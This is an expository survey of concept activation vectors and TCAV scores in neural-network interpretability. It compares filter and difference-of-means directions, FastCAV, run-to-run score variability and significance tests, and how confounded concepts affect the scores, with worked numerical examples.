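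At level 1, where the model was less accurate, the scores differed from the doctors' rules. HMA, a category of aneurysms, had a relatively high score, although doctors associate it with more severe disease. The model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which is consistent with this result. When the expert saw the scores, she said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

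The researchers wanted specialists to use TCAV this way, reading scores for concepts from their own field to see what might be wrong with a model. But this was one expert's judgement, and the match between the score and the errors doesn't prove that HMA caused them. To test the expert's suggestion, the researchers would have to reduce the model's dependence on HMA and count how many level 1 eyes it still graded as level 2.

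## Which direction should stand for the concept?

Kim and colleagues took the CAV from a classifier that separates concept examples from reference examples. TCAV then uses this vector to represent how the activations change when an input gains the concept. The direction that best separates the two sets can differ from the direction of that change, and the difference can change a TCAV score from 1 to 0.

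### Filters and patterns

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns, following earlier work on brain imaging. A filter is a list of weights for reading a signal out of the activations, and a pattern is the change the signal makes to the activations.

To write both as formulas, let aᵢ be the activations of example i, and let its label tᵢ be 1 for a concept example and 0 for a reference example. A filter predicts the label from the activations. Ridge regression, for instance, finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

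Σ (tᵢ − w·aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ controls the penalty on large weights. Support vector machines and logistic regression measure the errors differently, but they also predict labels from activations.

A pattern reverses the prediction and estimates the activations from the label. It consists of the vector p that, together with a vector c, minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − tᵢp − c‖²

Here c stands for the typical activations without the concept, and p for what the concept adds to them. Because the label has only two values, the solution is simply the difference of means:

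p = m_C − m_N

where m_C is the mean activation of the concept examples and m_N that of the reference examples. Dividing p by its length gives a CAV.

Each coordinate of p depends only on the examples' values for that coordinate. The weights of a filter depend on one another, because a classifier can use one coordinate to correct for noise in another. Linear discriminant analysis, an older type of linear classifier, makes the relationship explicit. Its weights are proportional to

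Σ⁻¹(m_C − m_N)

where Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within each set. If all coordinates vary by the same amount and independently of one another, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ changes only the length of the vector, and the filter and the pattern point the same way. Otherwise they usually don't.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a layer has two activations, a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is noise unrelated to the concept. Adding the concept to an input raises a₁ by 1 and leaves a₂ unchanged.

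If the noise has the same average in both sets, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change that the concept makes. A classifier can separate the sets better by subtracting the noise, since a₁ − a₂ = t for every example. Its weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1), and the CAV is (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71). The CAV gives a₂ as much weight as a₁, although a₂ alone contains no information about the concept.

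Now suppose the logit is a₁ + 2a₂, so the gradient is (1, 2) for every input. The difference of means gives a sensitivity of 1, and the filter gives (1 − 2)/√2 = −0.71. The TCAV scores are 1 and 0, respectively. The first score is correct, because adding the concept raises the logit by 1. A step along the filter adds some of the concept but also reduces the noise, and this logit depends more on the noise.

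The filter, a₁ − a₂, is still the better detector. It classifies every example correctly, while a threshold on a₁ alone classifies only 69% correctly if n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Judging CAVs by their accuracy on held-out examples, which is the usual check, would therefore lead us to choose the direction that gives the wrong score.

The difference of means also has a weakness, because it cannot separate the concept from a confounder. Suppose n is on average 0.5 higher in the concept set, perhaps because the striped pictures were mostly taken outdoors and the random ones were not. The difference of means is then (1.5, 0.5), or (0.95, 0.32) after scaling to length 1. The filter stays at (0.71, −0.71), because a₁ − a₂ still equals t.

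The table compares the sensitivities for three logits. The second column gives the change in each logit when an input gains the concept and the noise stays the same.

| Logit | True effect of the concept | Filter | Difference of means, equal noise | Difference of means, noise shifted by 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ + 2a₂ | 1 | −0.71 | 1 | 1.58 |
| a₂ | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| a₁ − 4a₂ | 1 | 3.54 | 1 | −0.32 |

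With equal noise, the difference of means is right each time. With shifted noise, it attributes the confounder's effect to the concept in the second row and gets the sign wrong in the third. An analyst can avoid these errors by choosing reference examples that share the confounder, such as outdoor pictures without stripes, but must notice the confounder first.

Real concepts often have this problem. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" are similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men.

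### Tests with known directions

Pahde and colleagues ran a two-dimensional simulation much like this example, in which the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). They added noise along a line and rotated the line by an angle τ. The difference of means kept pointing along (1, 0). For the filter, they proved that classifiers tend to prefer a direction proportional to (1, w₂), where

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

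and σ² is the variance of additional noise that is equal in all directions. At τ = 45° and σ² = 0.5, w₂ is −0.5, so this direction is about 27° away from the concept. With less of the additional noise, the angle increases towards 45°.

Scale also affects a filter. If someone multiplies one coordinate of the activations by 1,000, that coordinate of the difference of means grows by the same factor. Logistic regression without a penalty divides its weight by 1,000 instead, since this leaves its predictions unchanged. The gradient with respect to that coordinate also shrinks by a factor of 1,000. In the dot product, this cancels the change in the difference of means, so the sign of the sensitivity stays the same, but it compounds the change in the filter, so the sign can flip. Pahde and colleagues note that people who train CAVs rarely rescale the activations first. Rescaling improved the filters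 in their experiments, but the difference of means remained closer to the true direction.

Another simulation used TCAV itself. The logit was a₁ − a₂ and the concept's direction was (1, 1), so adding the concept did not change the logit. The difference of means gave a sensitivity of zero at every noise angle, but the filter's sensitivity changed with the angle.

Pahde and colleagues equate zero sensitivity with an expected TCAV score of 0.5. A sensitivity of exactly zero would give a score of 0, but a CAV computed from real data will be slightly off. The sensitivity will be slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others, so the average score over many runs should be close to 0.5. If a filter is off in the same direction in every run, these errors don't average out. The scores will be similar across runs, and the concept will pass the significance test even though it has no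 effect.

### FunnyBirds

For a test on real networks, Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, which generates pictures of artificial birds from interchangeable parts. They made ten classes, each defined by a single part. Four classes have a yellow beak of a particular shape, and the other six wings of a particular shape and colour. All the other parts vary at random, so a network can recognise a class only by its defining part. Each class had 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures.

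The generator also provides a true direction for each picture. To find it, the researchers replaced the bird's defining part with another one, left the rest unchanged, and subtracted the new activations from the original ones. They did the same for skin lesions with and without an added timestamp, and for X-rays of hands with and without extra brightness. In all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the filters were at each of the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. But the filters were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

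This measure somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference in activations. It is still the right measure for TCAV, which is supposed to show what happens to the logit when the concept is added. The random parts also make confounders unlikely, so the test provides little evidence about cases like beards and neckties.

Pahde and colleagues then calculated TCAV scores for each class and its defining part. They reported the scores' distance from 0.5, averaged over the ten classes, which can be at most 0.5. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and of EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means reached this maximum. The filters fell short of it, although most classified more than 90% of unseen examples correctly. Nearly all the scores, including those from filters, also differed significantly from 0.5 over 500 CAVs, so an analyst who checked only accuracy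 and significance would not have noticed the problem with the filters.

Maps of where the sensitivity came from suggest a reason. For the difference of means, the positive contributions were concentrated on the part that defines the class. The filters picked up noise all over the picture, and for some pictures of wings in VGG16 their negative contributions outweighed the positive ones, so the wings appeared to lower the network's score for the class they define.

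The distance from 0.5 can hide this error because scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5. A direction that got the sign wrong for every picture would look perfect. Reporting the scores themselves would have been a stricter test.

In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum of 0.5. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity being spread over the whole picture, which made noise in irrelevant places matter less. A simpler explanation may be that the activations came from the last block, where each CAV could score only 0 or 1, as with ResNet-50, and both scores count as perfect.

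*Navigating Neural Space* also uses a different set of inputs. It takes the share of positive sensitivities over the inputs that contain the concept, whereas Kim and colleagues take it over all inputs of a class. This makes no difference for the birds, since every bird in a class has the defining part. For stripes and zebras, the new set could include striped shirts and leave out any zebra picture without the "striped" label, so scores from the two definitions are not always comparable.

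### Retraining a network with a CAV

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to make networks stop relying on a concept. They trained networks to classify skin lesions after adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures, which encouraged the networks to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. They then continued training with an additional penalty, the square of the conceptual sensitivity to the timestamp. If the CAV points the right way, this penalty should make the networks ignore timestamps.

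VGG16 classified 28% of pictures with a timestamp correctly before the correction, 36% after correction with a support vector machine's CAV, and 69% after correction with the difference of means. Its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed (82%, 81% and 80%).

The advantage was much smaller in other networks. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 51% to 68% with the support vector machine and to 71% with the difference of means. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 67% to 72% with logistic regression and to 73% with the difference of means, but fell to 61% with the support vector machine. The difference of means was the best or nearly the best choice in every network, but VGG16 was the only one where a filter failed badly and the difference of means succeeded.

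Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters for detecting whether an input contains a concept. Some interpretable models, for example, score an input on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores. The scoring step only has to separate examples that contain a concept from examples that don't. The same choice comes up in language models, where researchers often use a difference of means for steering.

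### FastCAV

The difference of means is also cheap to compute. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, define the CAV as the direction from the mean m of all examples, concept and reference together, to the mean of the concept examples:

v = (m_C − m) / ‖m_C − m‖

FastCAV uses the vector m_C − m, where m_C is the mean activation of the concept examples and m is the mean over all examples. With n_C concept examples and n_N reference examples, this vector equals n_N / (n_C + n_N) times (m_C − m_N), where m_N is the reference mean. The factor is positive, so scaling the vector to length 1 removes it. FastCAV therefore gives the same direction as the difference of means, whatever the sizes of the two sets.

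Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with support vector machines on eight image classifiers, using 60 concept examples and 60 random pictures for each CAV. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times faster. These figures are consistent with their results for the last layer before the output. At that layer of ResNet-50, one CAV took 0.3 seconds with FastCAV and 13.8 seconds with a support vector machine. The 500 CAVs that Kim and colleagues typically used would take two and a half minutes instead of almost two hours.

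FastCAV's speedup is large partly because it was measured against a support vector machine. In a smaller comparison on ResNet-50, ridge classification was about nine times faster than the support vector machine, though still about 20 times slower than FastCAV. Ridge classification was also the most accurate of the three, at 93%, followed by FastCAV at 89% and the support vector machine at 87%.

In the main comparison, FastCAV separated unseen examples about as well as the support vector machine. The filter was a much better detector in the worked example, but a filter has to learn from the examples which noise to subtract, and 120 pictures are very few for a layer with 100,000 coordinates. Full linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the noise explicitly, reached only 72% on ResNet-50.

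The two directions also get closer when there are few examples and many coordinates. The weights of a support vector machine are a weighted sum of its support vectors, the examples that lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In the networks that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, 52–88% of the concept examples and 79–100% of the random ones were support vectors. If every example were a support vector and weights were equal within each set, the sum would point along the difference of means. The researchers also prove that the directions match under assumptions they admit are strong, including noise that is equal in all directions.

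The cosine similarity between the two CAVs, averaged over all tested layers, was 0.81–0.90 depending on the network, or angles of about 26–36°. These angles are small for spaces in which two random directions are almost perpendicular. At the last layer before the output, however, the similarity fell to 0.68 for one network, an angle of about 47°. In the worked example, the filter and the pattern gave opposite scores although they are only 45° apart.

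Schmalwasser and colleagues found no such reversal when they ran TCAV with both FastCAV and a support vector machine on GoogLeNet's "ladybug" class. Both methods gave higher scores to "polka-dotted" and "striped" than to "zigzagged", especially in later layers. The researchers suspect that "striped" scored high because many ladybug pictures contain blades of grass. Nobody knows the correct scores for this class, so the agreement shows that FastCAV can replace the support vector machine without changing the conclusions, but not that the conclusions are right.

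The speed makes larger studies practical. The researchers followed texture concepts through the training of a ResNet-50, computing CAVs against 100 random sets after every pass through the training data. CAV accuracy, which measures only what the activations encode, rose as the network improved and jumped when the network's own accuracy jumped. In a ranking of concepts by how early and how well a CAV could detect them, "wave" came first in the network's first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

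### Concepts without a single direction

Filters and differences of means both assume that one direction fits the concept everywhere in the layer. Suppose instead that the concept is "unusual lighting" and that a single activation measures brightness, with −1 for very dark pictures, 0 for normal ones and 1 for very bright ones. If half of the concept examples are at −1 and half at 1, their mean is 0, so the difference from the mean of the normal pictures is also 0. No single threshold separates the two sets either.

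Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the direction with a region of the activation space. A region can have a curved boundary or several parts, such as one for dark pictures and one for bright ones. They report that regions capture the distribution of concepts better than CAVs do, and that region-based explanations of whole classes agree better with human annotations. Region-based explanations also stay the same under certain symmetries of the activation space.

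The drawback of using a region is that it has no single direction along which to take a derivative. We can count how many pictures of a class fall inside the region, but this shows only that the pictures contain the concept, not that the logit depends on it. A flexible boundary also overfits more easily, which is a concern with only 50 or 60 examples.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the derivative and drop the assumption of a fixed direction. Their method estimates how a small change in a concept affects the prediction, even if the concept is a non-linear function of the activations. Let g(a) be a function that predicts how strongly the concept is present. The smallest step that increases g follows its gradient, and the change in the logit per unit of g along this step is

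∇h · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²

with both gradients taken at the input's activations. For the lighting example, g(a) = a² works. Its gradient is 2a, so the step goes towards brighter at a bright picture and towards darker at a dark one. If g is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the formula gives the ordinary sensitivity divided by the length of the classifier's weights. The sign, and hence the TCAV score, doesn't change.

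This approach requires a good differentiable model of the concept and a second gradient for every input. It also provides no single vector to inspect or add to the activations. And it doesn't solve the problem with filters, because g is still a predictor of the concept. In the worked example, the best predictor is g(a) = a₁ − a₂. For the logit a₁ + 2a₂, the formula gives (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, which again has the wrong sign.

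### Directions from words

All these methods need examples of the concept, and collecting them can be expensive, especially in medicine. Two methods for image classifiers use words instead, with the help of a vision-language model such as CLIP. Such a model turns pictures and text into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of a striped shirt ends up near the text "stripes".

*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) starts with a common pool of pictures that need no concept labels. The vision-language model rates how well each picture matches the concept's name. Training then adjusts a vector in the target network until the network's activations along it reproduce these ratings, and three more modules refine the result. The vector therefore predicts the concept from the activations, which makes it a filter in the sense used above. Like a classifier's weights, it could subtract unrelated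 noise, even though nobody collected concept examples.

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) computes the concept vector from text, using a trained linear layer M that converts CLIP's vectors into the target network's activations. If e is CLIP's vector for the word "stripes", then Me is the concept vector, and TCAV takes the derivative along it as before. Once M is trained, a user can test a new idea immediately by supplying another word or phrase. In early experiments on chest X-rays and ImageNet, the method gave reasonable explanations that helped debug the networks.

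This convenient method depends on both CLIP and the translation. CLIP must have learned the concept, which is less certain for a rare finding on an X-ray than for stripes. Its vector for "beard" may also include things that usually appear with beards, so CLIP's training data can introduce a confounder even if the user's pictures don't.

A contest entry also used TextCAVs to find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network to make it give a chosen answer. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes how the entry tested many concepts on both the trojaned network and an ordinary pretrained one, then listed, for each class, the five concepts whose sensitivity differed most between the two. The comparison was needed because most of the concepts with the highest sensitivity in the trojaned network would have had nothing to do with the trojan.

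## How much does a TCAV score change from run to run?

Every run of TCAV draws a new set of reference examples, which gives a slightly different CAV and possibly a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau describe users who get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and so can't tell whether the concept raises the logit or has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by averaging many runs. Later work examined what the averaging achieves, and two papers give opposite advice on how to use a limited number of examples.

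### Why the CAV settles down

The effect is easiest to see with the difference of means. The concept examples stay the same in every run, so only the mean of the N reference examples changes. The variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N. Wenkmann and Garreau measure a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its coordinates. For the difference of means, before scaling to length 1, this gives exactly

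variability = V / N

where V is the same sum for the activations of a single reference example. Ten times as many reference examples reduce the variance by a factor of 10 and the typical deviation by a factor of about 3.2.

Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for it. They keep the concept examples fixed and let N grow to infinity. The classifier's constant b then falls towards minus infinity, because almost any example is more likely to be a reference example. The weights approach a fixed limit. For large N, their remaining error behaves like an average over the reference examples, so it is roughly normal with a variance proportional to 1/N. The proof requires that the reference activations surround the mean of the concept activations and have few extreme values. It also assumes that the weights converge, and establishes how fast they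 do. A similar theorem covers the support vector machine.

The variation in the sensitivity S(x) shrinks at the same rate, because for a given input S(x) is a weighted sum of the CAV's coordinates, and the weights (the gradient) are the same in every run. With many reference examples, S(x) fluctuates around a limit μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N, where σ depends on the input.

### Why the score may not

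The TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities. If the errors are normal, a run gives an input a positive sensitivity with probability

Φ(√N·μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. As N grows, this goes to 1 if μ is positive and to 0 if μ is negative. But if μ is zero, it is one half for every N. The sensitivity gets closer and closer to zero, while its sign remains a coin toss. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. The network may be quite certain that a borderline picture shows a zebra, since only the sensitivity has to be near zero.

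Few inputs will have a μ of exactly zero, but a small μ has much the same effect until the number of reference examples is large. If μ is 2% of σ, the chance of a positive sign is 53% with 10 reference examples, 64% with 300, and 98% with 10,000.

Borderline inputs also tend to change sign together, because they all depend on the same CAV. Suppose 10 of 50 zebra pictures are borderline. If their signs were independent, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and testing more pictures would reduce it. If all ten change sign together, the score jumps by 0.2 and has a standard deviation of 0.1, and testing more pictures doesn't reduce it if the same proportion are borderline. At a layer followed only by linear operations, all the inputs change sign together.

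### Measurements on images, tables and text

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. For each N they trained 50 CAVs, drawing the reference examples from pools that ranged from 1,000 examples for images to 50,000 for text. They measured how much the CAVs and the scores varied, and repeated the procedure ten times.

TCAV needs a single output number to differentiate, and the choice depended on the model:

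- For ResNet-50, it was the logit for "zebra". The concepts were striped, zigzagged and dotted textures.
- A small network predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its concepts, "male" and "female", came from a column of the table, and its output was the score for an income class.
- A BERT classifier rated film reviews as positive or negative, and the output was the score for a sentiment class. Hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives defined the concepts.
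- CLIP has no fixed classes, so the output was the cosine similarity between a zebra picture and the text "a photo of a zebra". The paper also gives image-text similarity as the output for LLaVA-1.5, a model that generates text about pictures.
- SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small generative language model, processed the same film reviews as BERT. The description of this experiment names no output. This doesn't affect the variability of the CAVs, which depends only on activations, but it leaves the meaning of the TCAV scores open.

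Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the CAVs' variability fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant in most. The curves they fitted to their results, which have the form a/N + b, support a more qualified conclusion. The term b is the variance that more reference examples would not remove. The table shows the standard deviation these curves imply for a single-run score at N = 10 and N = 300.

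| Layer | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.08 → 0.02 |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.09 | 0.13 → 0.03 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.04 |

With the difference of means, the variance (the square of these figures) fell by a factor of 10 to 30, where a pure 1/N law would give 30. The variance of the score levels off most clearly with the support vector machine, but that classifier's CAVs also kept varying. In layer2 of ResNet-50, their variability fell only from 0.79 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 to 0.03 for the difference of means. So part of the remaining variance in the scores probably comes from CAVs that still vary rather than from borderline inputs. The argument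 about borderline inputs is sound, but these results don't show how much such inputs matter in practice.

Scores were least stable for the income network. Even with a support vector machine and 300 reference examples, the fitted standard deviations were still 0.24–0.32, so a concept that scored 0.7 on one run could score 0.4 on another.

Mean-based CAVs also gave more consistent scores than support vector machines on photographs of skin lesions. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.111 for TCAV scores from a mean-based CAV and 0.268 for those from a support vector machine. The average p-value was also lower, at 0.029 compared with 0.056. *E-TCAV* presents the lower p-value as an advantage, but it is only desirable if the concept affects the network's output.

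Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples. Larger sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities, though the TCAV scores again improved less predictably. In the income network, starting the classifier's training from different random values made almost no difference, so most of the variation came from the choice of reference examples. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced this variation.

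### A soft vote

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which changes the score so that each input contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1. The parameter α, which is unrelated to the significance threshold, sets how sharply the contribution rises from 0 to 1 around S(x) = 0. When α is close to zero, every input contributes about one half, and when α is very large, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

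The right sharpness depends on how uncertain the sensitivity is. Schnoor and colleagues model S(x) for a given input as normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N, where N now counts all the random examples behind the CAV, including the concept examples. They single out two values of α:

α† = √N / σ

α* = √N / (σ√(s − 1))

The first choice is calibrated, meaning that Φ(α†S) is the probability that μ is positive given the observed S, if every value of μ was equally plausible beforehand. The second imitates multi-run TCAV with s runs but needs only one CAV. For each input, it has the same average as multi-run TCAV, and its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept (μ = 0), the variance is about a third smaller.

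Each input has its own gradient and so its own uncertainty, which a single σ for the whole class would misrepresent. Schnoor and colleagues therefore estimate a standard deviation τ for each input and average Φ(κS/τ) over the class, with κ = 1 for the calibrated score and κ = 1/√(s − 1) for the imitation. The spread of sensitivities across the zebra pictures can't replace τ, because it also includes real differences between the pictures.

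For the difference of means, estimating τ is easy. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with the activations of every example, and then calculates

τ² = (variance over reference examples) / n_N + (variance over concept examples) / n_C

where n_N and n_C are the sizes of the two sets. This avoids storing a covariance matrix with 100,000 rows. If an input has S = 0.02 and τ = 0.05, the hard vote counts it as 1. The calibrated vote is Φ(0.4) = 0.66, and the imitation of five runs gives Φ(0.2) = 0.58.

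### A weak concept and five runs

Schnoor and colleagues illustrate the methods with an input for which √N·μ/σ = 0.4. This signal is weak because the true sensitivity, though positive, is only 0.4 times its standard deviation. For example, μ could be 2% of σ with a budget of 400 examples. Splitting the budget into five runs leaves 80 examples for each, which reduces the signal by a factor of √5, to 0.18. Each run then gets the right sign with probability Φ(0.18) = 0.571, compared with Φ(0.4) = 0.655 for one CAV trained on the whole budget.

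The table follows from the paper's formulas. The correct vote is 1, because μ is positive, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. The last column gives the error for a stronger signal of 2.

| Method | Mean score | Variance | Error, signal 0.4 | Error, signal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One CAV, hard vote | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 | 0.023 |
| Average of five runs, hard votes | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 | 0.065 |
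| One CAV, soft vote with α* | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 | 0.050 |
| One CAV, calibrated vote with α† | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 | 0.023 |

Averaging five runs reduces the variance by more than three quarters, but it also pulls the mean towards 0.5. For the weak signal, this reduces the error overall. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 for that signal, which is better than the single hard vote and only slightly worse than the other methods. For the strong signal, splitting the budget nearly triples the error. The calibrated vote does reasonably well in both cases because it moves towards 0 or 1 only when the sensitivity is large compared with its uncertainty.

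These figures are for one input, but they also apply to a whole class at a layer followed only by linear operations. At earlier layers, inputs whose directional derivatives have a clear sign make the class score steadier.

### A test on bird attributes

Schnoor and colleagues then tested the methods on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They put a new non-linear classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it three times from different random starts. They tested ten attributes on ten bird classes, with budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. For every combination, they drew the examples 250 times, computed each CAV as a difference of means, and compared one hard vote, an average of five runs and the two soft votes.

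The variance of the class score fell as the budget grew for all four methods. It was highest for the single hard vote and lowest for the soft vote with α*, which stayed close in accuracy to the five-run average. Replacing a hard vote with the corresponding soft one hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so the main benefit was more reliable individual scores.

To judge accuracy, the researchers took the correct signs from a reference CAV computed on a separate, larger set of examples. They built this reference in two ways. The pooled CAV compared all the birds that had an attribute with all those that didn't, so it may partly represent species, because some species have the attribute far more often. The balanced CAV compared birds within each species and then averaged the differences. The calibrated vote did best against the pooled CAV, while the more cautious α* was generally better against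 the balanced one.

The error of some soft votes, measured against the balanced CAV, rose slightly as the budget grew. More examples made the CAV more precise, but it was still a pooled CAV, so it converged to a somewhat different direction from the balanced one. A calibrated score of 0.9 therefore accounts for uncertainty in the estimate but not for a confounder in the examples. Neither reference CAV shows what the network would do if a bird really gained the attribute.

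### Several small runs or one large one?

For TCAV scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs, each with a modest number of reference examples. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all the available examples and combining it with a soft vote. Both groups would use all the examples for one CAV if the goal is to use the CAV itself for steering or for removing a bias.

The first recommendation assumes that the analyst keeps the hard vote and that a substantial part of the score's variance doesn't shrink with N. The fitted curves show when splitting helps. If one run has variance a/N + b, and an analyst divides R reference examples among s independent runs, the variance of the average is

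(a·s/R + b) / s = a/R + b/s

Splitting reduces only the second term. For logistic regression on layer2 of ResNet-50, the curve with R = 2,000 predicts a variance of 0.0014 for one run and 0.00015 for ten, although this extrapolates well beyond the 300 examples in the data. In an actual experiment with 2,000 reference pictures, the variance also fell as the number of runs rose. For the difference of means in BERT's encoder layer 4, b is practically zero, so splitting would not help.

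Wenkmann and Garreau also study only stability, and say that their analysis doesn't determine which method gives the best results. Their recommendation doesn't account for the pull towards 0.5, which is stronger when each run uses fewer examples and doesn't shrink with more runs. If μ is 10% of σ, the mean score is 0.69 with 25 examples per run, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400. Multi-run scores are therefore comparable only if their runs used sets of the same size.

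The second recommendation assumes that each sensitivity is approximately normal and that the analyst can estimate its uncertainty well. The guarantee that the soft vote's variance is no larger than that of multi-run TCAV uses the true covariance, but analysts have only an estimate. The guarantee also assumes that multi-run TCAV divides both the concept and reference examples among the runs. Most analysts reuse the same concept examples in every run, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

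For the usual score, it is reasonable to use the difference of means with a few runs and to state the number of examples per run. The calibrated vote makes better use of the data, but its score has a slightly different meaning, the average probability that a sensitivity is positive. Computing one CAV from all the examples and using a *hard* vote is the riskiest option for a weak concept, and neither paper recommends it.

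### What the significance test misses

The two papers also treat the concept examples differently. Wenkmann and Garreau treat them as fixed, so in their analysis the CAV's variability vanishes as the number of reference examples grows. Schnoor and colleagues treat them, like the reference examples, as a random sample, so their formula for τ² includes a term that remains however many reference examples are used. With 50 concept examples and equal variances in both sets, going from 50 reference examples to infinitely many only halves τ².

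The t-test on repeated runs doesn't account for this term. With enough runs, even a tiny difference from 0.5 becomes significant. A meaningless concept can therefore pass the test, because its average may not approach 0.5. The runs share their concept examples, and any accidental feature of these examples shifts the CAV the same way in every run. Adding runs gives a more precise estimate of this shift but doesn't average it out.

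The problem can be large. Suppose the "concept" is just 50 random pictures, and each run compares them with 50 new random pictures, using the difference of means at a layer followed only by linear operations, so each run scores 0 or 1. By chance, the mean of the 50 fixed pictures differs from the mean of all pictures, typically by about as much as the mean of a new reference set does. If it differs by one standard deviation in the direction that raises the logit, 84% of the runs will score 1.

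If the activations are normally distributed, such a random "concept" is equally likely to have any long-run average score between 0 and 1. The test with a threshold of 0.025 should pass 2.5% of these meaningless concepts, but it would pass about 36% with ten runs and about 90% with 500. The exact shares would differ at earlier layers, but the runs would still share an error. Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs, as Nicolson and colleagues do, doesn't remove this error, because the concept runs still share their examples.

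*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in GoogLeNet. The researchers tested two seemingly unrelated combinations, colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV's t-test found a significant effect in 100% of cases. They then tried a permutation test with their own variant of TCAV, which takes an actual step along the CAV instead of a derivative. This test found effects in 5% of cases for aprons and 13% for sharks, and in none after correction for multiple testing.

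The 100% may overstate the error rate, because the researchers chose these combinations by intuition. GoogLeNet could well use colour to recognise aprons, or smooth texture to recognise sharks. The comparison also changes both the score and the test. Still, Pfau and colleagues find that the t-test underestimates how much scores vary for meaningless directions, and that these scores don't follow a normal distribution.

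A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels of the examples, training a CAV on the shuffled labels and recording its score, typically hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the score from the real labels. More shuffles give a more accurate estimate of the spread of scores from shuffled labels but don't narrow it, so repetition alone can't make a small deviation significant. An analyst who prefers repeated runs can at least draw new concept examples for each run, so that the effect of choosing a particular set shows up as variation between the scores.

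## Does a concept vector capture only its concept?

With enough examples, a CAV hardly changes from run to run, but its direction may still mix the concept with something that often accompanies it. The direction also depends on the layer, the collection the pictures come from, and where the concept appears in each picture.

Nicolson and colleagues studied three such effects with Elements, a collection of computer-generated pictures that each show four simple shapes. They controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object, so they knew which combinations a network saw in training. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The researchers also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

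### Two concepts that always appear together

Suppose a layer has two activations, where a₁ is 1 if a picture contains a triangle and a₂ is 1 if it contains something red. The logit is h(a) = a₁, so the network uses the triangle and ignores the colour. A linear classifier can detect red perfectly by reading a₂, but its accuracy shows only that the layer encodes red. The CAV for red is (0, 1), and the logit's sensitivity to it is 0, which is correct.

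Now suppose all the concept examples for "red" show red triangles, while the reference examples contain neither triangles nor anything red. The activations are (1, 1) for the concept examples and (0, 0) for the reference examples. A support vector machine and the difference of means both give the CAV (0.71, 0.71), and the classifier is still 100% accurate on pictures like these. But the sensitivity is now 0.71, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1 for an effect that comes entirely from the triangle.

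The analyst can't work back from this number to the right answer, because very different networks produce it:

| Logit | Effect of a triangle | Effect of red | Sensitivity along the "red" CAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2a₁ − a₂ | 2 | −1 | 0.71 |

In the last row, red lowers the logit. The derivative along a mixed direction is a weighted sum of the effects of red and triangle, so neither effect can be recovered from it alone. Computing a CAV for "triangle" from the same pictures wouldn't help, because it would be the same vector. If the examples included some red squares and green triangles, a classifier could learn to use a₂ alone, but the difference of means would still have a triangle component if triangles were more common among the red pictures.

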